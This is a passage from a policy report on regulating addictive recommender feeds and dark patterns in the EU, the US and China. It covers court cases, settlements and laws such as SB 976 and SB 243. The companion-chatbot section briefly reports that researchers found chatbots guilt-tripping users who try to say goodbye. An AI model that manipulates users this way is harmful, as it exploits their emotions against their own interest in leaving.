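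Critics also fear a repeat of cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of the new rules could turn out the same way. Domínguez de Olazábal expects that confusing settings would annoy people, companies would blame the EU, and someone would then propose weaker rules. As a safeguard, Article 29 of the draft forbids any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness rules, which a regulator could use against a switch buried six menus deep.

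Domínguez de Olazábal's legal objection is harder to answer. The draft doesn't make clear whether an addictive feature that can be switched off could still break the general ban on manipulative interfaces. If it couldn't, a company could defend such a feature by pointing to the off switch. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had proposed the opposite approach, under which addictive design would be presumed unfair if it removes natural stopping points or profiles people's emotions. The company would then have to justify the feature, rather than leaving users to find the setting that turns it off.

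Others object that the category has no scientific basis. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, points out that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and says there is no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It adds that a rule about "excessive" use could equally apply to books and television. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok argued along similar lines in the consultation. The company preferred the term "persuasive design", called screen time a poor measure of harm, and asked lawmakers to exempt platforms that the DSA already covers.

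ITIF is right that "addictive" suggests a diagnosis nobody can make, but the rule wouldn't depend on one. A regulator would have to show that compulsive use was foreseeable, and companies' own tests may provide that evidence. The comparison with books is a better objection, since thriller writers also try to keep people reading late into the night. Unlike an author, a recommender system can adjust what comes next to how long a particular person spent on the last item, but this difference applies less to infinite scroll. An off switch is also a mild remedy, so uncertain evidence can justify it more easily than a ban.

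Busch, a professor of European business law, praises the off switch and calls the Digital Fairness Act the largest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, thinks the proposal is too soft on addictive mechanisms and personalised advertising. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found that the Commission's preferred option had included a ban on personalised advertisements that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The draft, however, bans targeting based on profiling only for minors and for sensitive data, such as health data.

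The draft's definition of a vulnerable consumer may not help much either. It includes people affected by a "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's situation as well as from age or disability. But Domínguez de Olazábal observes that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how a person responds to commercial pressure. A recent bereavement might be grave enough to meet the definition, but ordinary loneliness might not, even though a companion app can exploit it just as easily.

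### Whether the law protects trust

These rules mostly protect the person using a service, but a recommender can also harm people who don't use it. If a feed convinces a man that most supporters of the other party are cheats, he may stop speaking to a neighbour who supports that party, and the neighbour loses a friend despite never having opened the app.

Consumer law doesn't protect people who are harmed by an app but aren't its customers. The Commission's memorandum discusses risks to consumers' economic interests and to their mental and physical wellbeing. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* cites a 2024 finding that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission now estimates that the new act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 for each person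 in the EU. There is no obvious way to include a loss of trust between neighbours in such estimates, even though EDRi's paper argues that design also affects how people take part in social and democratic life.

The AI Act covers harm to "another person" or a group, so harm to the neighbour could in theory count, but its preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of health and money. The ban also requires a decision, and coming to distrust half the country is a change of belief.

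The Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks comes closest to covering the erosion of social trust, because it includes harm to civic discourse and elections whether or not any individual user suffers. Trust isn't on the list, but the Commission could reasonably argue that a feed that makes people despise their opponents damages civic discourse. Facebook's internal documents and the 2023 audit of Twitter make that risk foreseeable enough that a platform has to assess it.

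Making a platform change its ranking would be harder, because the measures have to be proportionate. The new rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced hostility only slightly and cut the time people spent on Facebook, which Meta could call too large a loss for a small gain. X would have a weaker argument, because the same rankings increased time spent on X on average. The Commission could also ask platforms to test such changes on whole networks of friends.

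The Commission has already used this part of the law to investigate election risks. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok, days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election amid allegations of a covert campaign on the app. The case concerns trust in an institution more than trust between people. The part about TikTok's recommender system covers whether outsiders could exploit it with coordinated fake activity, not whether the system, working as designed, turns ordinary users against each other.

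## American lawsuits and state laws, and China's rules on algorithms

American governments have much less power than the European Commission to hold a platform responsible for what its feed shows people. The First Amendment protects most speech from government restriction, including much false or hateful speech. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of videos about dieting, her parents generally can't sue the platform for carrying those videos.

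So lawyers and legislators have targeted the design instead. They argue that infinite scroll is a fault in the product because it would have kept the girl watching whatever the videos were about. Much of the law they use is older than the internet. A company can be liable for negligence if it designs a product carelessly or fails to warn of a danger it should have known about, and consumer protection law forbids it to mislead people about the product's safety. States have also passed new laws for minors, whom American courts allow legislatures to protect more than adults.

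### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first test case over whether social media companies had designed their products to addict children. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health, according to Newsday (2026). Her lawyers blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. They also said the companies should have warned users of the risks, as Mealey's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled with her before the trial.

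After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). The Daily Journal reported that jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence, which was enough because a civil verdict in California needs only nine of the twelve jurors. The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice, so it could add punitive damages to the $3 million it awarded in compensation.

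| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |

These sums are tiny for companies worth trillions of dollars, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) points out. But thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and a thousand verdicts of this size would cost $6 billion.

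The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July 2026, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube also appealed within days. Google, which owns YouTube, told Good Morning America that YouTube is "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site".

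The verdict is compatible with the experiments that found small average effects. A jury decides whether a company's carelessness probably contributed to one person's harm, and a feature could badly harm a few people while barely affecting the rest. The case didn't address whether feeds make people hostile or distrustful, so the verdict isn't evidence that they do.

### The states' settlement with Meta

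The Los Angeles verdict was the second against the industry in two days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about dangers to children on its platforms.

A much larger case went to trial in a federal court in California on 18 August. State attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use and lied about the risks. They relied on consumer protection laws, such as California's false advertising law, and on a federal law that restricts collecting data from children under 13. Meta tried to stop the case by invoking Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed its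 appeal, according to *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office.

The two sides settled eight days into the trial. The agreement resolves the claims of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Georgia Attorney General's office (*Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History*, 2026). MLex (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar changes. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denies the allegations and still faces suits from individuals and school districts.

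*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18. They get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also block notifications by default at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes, and pay for an independent auditor who can report concerns to the states.

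Some of these terms go further than a state law could. Federal courts had blocked the parts of a California law that limited overnight notifications to minors and hid like counts from them by default, because those rules probably violated the First Amendment. Meta has now accepted similar restrictions in most of the country.

The settlement is less strict about the feed itself. Meta must offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised, but they have to opt in. If most of them never look at the setting, the recommender system will still select their posts for up to two hours a day.

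### Amazon's cancel button

Consumer protection law also produced the main American case on dark patterns. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon for signing people up to Prime, its paid membership, without their clear consent and then making it hard to leave. According to the FTC's complaint, people had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel online. Amazon's staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

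Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and to refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. It also had to give people an easy way to cancel Prime and a clear button for declining it, in place of one that said "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

That $2.5 billion is over 400 times what the Los Angeles jury awarded, partly because Amazon had so many customers. The wrong was also much easier to prove, because anyone could count the clicks and the harm appeared on people's bank statements. A feed that has learned which posts keep someone awake leaves no comparable record. The federal law behind the case, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, covers subscriptions and other recurring charges, so it would be little use against a free app that exploits people's attention.

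### What counts as an addictive feed

California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors. California's SB 976 covers any feed that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device (full definition quoted in US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). New York's SAFE for Kids Act uses much the same definition.

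| | California's SB 976 | New York's SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a minor can see without a parent's consent | Search results, and posts from creators the minor has expressly asked to see | Search results, and posts from accounts the minor follows |
| Main duty | Get a parent's consent before giving a known minor an addictive feed; let parents limit its use, with one hour a day as the default | Establish that a user is at least 18, or get a parent's consent |
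| Overnight notifications | A court has blocked the limits | None about these feeds from midnight to 6 a.m. without separate consent |
| Status in December 2026 | The feed rules are enforceable while the companies appeal; age checks are due by 1 January 2027 | Due to start on 25 January 2027; a trade group has sued |

Suppose a 15-year-old follows a football club, searches for guitar lessons and lingers on videos of skateboarding crashes. Without a parent's consent, an app could show him the club's posts and the guitar videos, but it couldn't use how long he watched the crashes to choose what to show him next.

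Both definitions are based on personalisation, and neither mentions engagement, compulsion or harm. A feed that used a teenager's history to find her calmer posts would therefore count as addictive, but one that showed every teenager the day's angriest arguments would not. Targeting personalisation makes the laws easier to enforce, but they miss some of what critics object to. They would probably still reduce the time teenagers spend scrolling, as a chronological feed did for adults on Facebook in 2020.

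New York's law affects adults too, because a platform can't recognise a minor without checking everyone's age. Vielkind (2026), in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, reports that under the final rules large platforms must use outside services for this and can't require government identification. One such service scans the user's face or looks up where an email address has appeared before. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued on 23 November 2026. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports its argument that the law interferes with how platforms arrange speech and burdens adults' privacy. The state replies that the law addresses the way certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms.

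California went further in September 2026 by enacting AB 1709. From 1 January 2027, the law forbids platforms to use "psychologically exploitative" features on children aged 15 and under. Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate lawsuits against it in November (Smalley, 2026, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*). The companies argue that the law violates free speech and Section 230 and takes decisions away from parents.

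### Whether ranking is speech

A law that restricts a feed has to meet a demanding constitutional test if the feed is the company's own expression, as a newspaper's front page is. In the leading case, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show, even though other people wrote them.

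But the majority said it was not addressing feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the same doubt in a separate opinion, asking what should happen if an algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. Much of engagement-based ranking works this way, so the case did not settle whether the majority's reasoning covers those feeds.

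NetChoice first challenged SB 976 as a whole, and Judge Edward Davila declined to block its feed rules in 2024 because the group hadn't shown that most of the feeds the law covers are expressive. The Ninth Circuit agreed in September 2025. According to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supported the law in court, the judges faulted NetChoice for not building a factual record. They said some feeds may express a platform's own message while others mostly reflect the preferences users reveal through their behavior, so a court would have to examine each company's feed separately.

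Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately and described how their systems work. Meta (2025) argued that its feeds are the same kind of edited compilation that the Supreme Court had protected.

Davila rejected this in August 2026. He divided the process into two stages. In the first, a company applies its written rules and removes posts that, for example, promote self-harm. Removing them is expressive because people at the company have judged such posts to be bad, and SB 976 still allows it. In the second, models predict what each user will like, comment on or finish watching. Davila wrote that the resulting feed is "merely a mirror" of what each user already seems to like, and that a company showing someone cat videos isn't doing so because its board thinks cats are good.

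The companies answered that their employees choose the algorithm's goal. Davila replied that deciding to maximise engagement isn't a message either, because it leaves the algorithm to determine which content to promote. This part of the ruling is the most open to dispute, because when Facebook decided to give comments far more weight than likes, its employees were choosing which kinds of activity to encourage. But the scoring ignored what the comments said, which supports Davila's view that the feed had no message of its own.

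Comparing a feed to a mirror also fits poorly with the case for the law. If a feed only showed people their own interests, it would be hard to see why a state should protect anyone from it. The 2023 audit of Twitter suggests that a ranked feed reflects people's reactions better than their wishes. In October, California told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Something can shape behaviour without expressing an opinion, as a slot machine does, so the ruling and the state's argument can both be right.

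Another objection concerns teenagers' own rights. According to Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that SB 976 stops young people from using tools that help them find other people's speech. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, makes a similar complaint about minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answered that minors can still search for anything they like. They can, but a lonely gay teenager in a small town may not know what to search for. A recommendation might lead her to a community she had never heard of, though it might also lead her to something harmful.

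Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, says the ruling gives other states a template. That template is uncertain for now, because Davila was deciding only whether to suspend the rules before a full trial, and he noted that further evidence could show them to be unconstitutional. Later in August he refused to suspend them during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The lawsuit over New York's law is in a different federal circuit, where judges don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

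### When a recommendation is the platform's own

If a feed counts as the platform's own speech, the platform could lose its immunity. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania, Nylah Anderson, died after copying a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. When her mother sued, TikTok claimed immunity under Section 230 because someone else had made the video.

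In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states let the case go ahead. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for other people's content. The judges reasoned that if choosing and arranging posts is a platform's own expression, as the Supreme Court had said in *Moody*, then a recommendation is the platform's own content and Section 230 doesn't protect it. They gave weight to the girl not having searched for the video.

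Another federal appeals court disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), where the plaintiff claimed that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. The court held that Section 230 barred the claim, because arranging other people's posts is part of what publishers do.

Companies challenge state restrictions on their feeds by arguing that the selection is their own speech, but when a grieving parent sues, they say the content is somebody else's. If other courts followed the argument in *Anderson*, a company could claim either free-speech protection or immunity for its recommendations, but not both.

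The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* says Davila's ruling calls into question whether courts will see the trade-off this way. If a personalised feed isn't the platform's expression, the reasoning in *Anderson* no longer applies, and the company might recover its immunity. But a plaintiff could also treat the feed as the company's own conduct, like a badly designed car, and argue that Section 230 never covered it. If a court agreed, the company would have neither First Amendment protection nor Section 230 immunity. The second reading fits the recent design cases better, though the Supreme Court hasn't chosen between them.

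### Companion chatbots

Section 230 gives companies less protection for companion chatbots, because their own software writes the messages. States have still regulated these apps lightly, mostly by requiring warnings and emergency plans.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer-service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. The company must also have a published procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide, which includes referring them to a crisis service. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break, and it must take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a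 breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A New York law in force since November 2025 also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human.

None of these duties would stop a chatbot from making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye, a tactic that researchers found on several companion apps. An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps against giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as gambling does, but legislators removed that provision. The final law treats companion chatbots mainly as a danger to people in crisis. In September 2026, California added a requirement that AI companies adopt safeguards against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*.

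### China's rules on algorithms

China regulates recommender systems directly, for adults as well as children. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect on 1 March 2022, forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations or choose an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics. They must also let users select or delete the labels the system assigns to them.

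A widower whose feed had filled with videos about loss could therefore delete a label such as "bereavement", if he found one. This might help less than he expects, because most of the patterns a modern system learns have no label.

Companies must also file details of some algorithms with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of launching a service that uses them. In August 2022 the regulator published short descriptions of the first 30 algorithms filed, from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The descriptions roughly explained what each algorithm was for but did not include its weights.

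In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft barred companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It required them to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over if a user spoke clearly of suicide. It also barred them from obstructing users who wanted to leave, which addresses the guilt-tripping goodbye more directly than SB 243 does.

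Most of what outsiders know about enforcement comes from the regulator's own announcements. From November 2024 to February 2025, the regulator ran a campaign that required platforms to look for problems such as manipulated trending lists and "information cocoons", its term for feeds that show people an ever narrower range of content. Fines under the 2022 provisions are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), though the regulator can also order a service to suspend updates. The large apps added switches for turning off personalisation, but there is no good public evidence on how many people use them or whether the rules have reduced compulsive use.

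Critics object that these powers also help the state control opinion, and the text of the provisions supports them. Platforms have to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", official terms for content the Communist Party approves of. The duty to file applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, whether or not they are addictive. Users who turn off personalised recommendations will still see approved content, because the provisions also direct platforms to feature it on home pages and trending lists.
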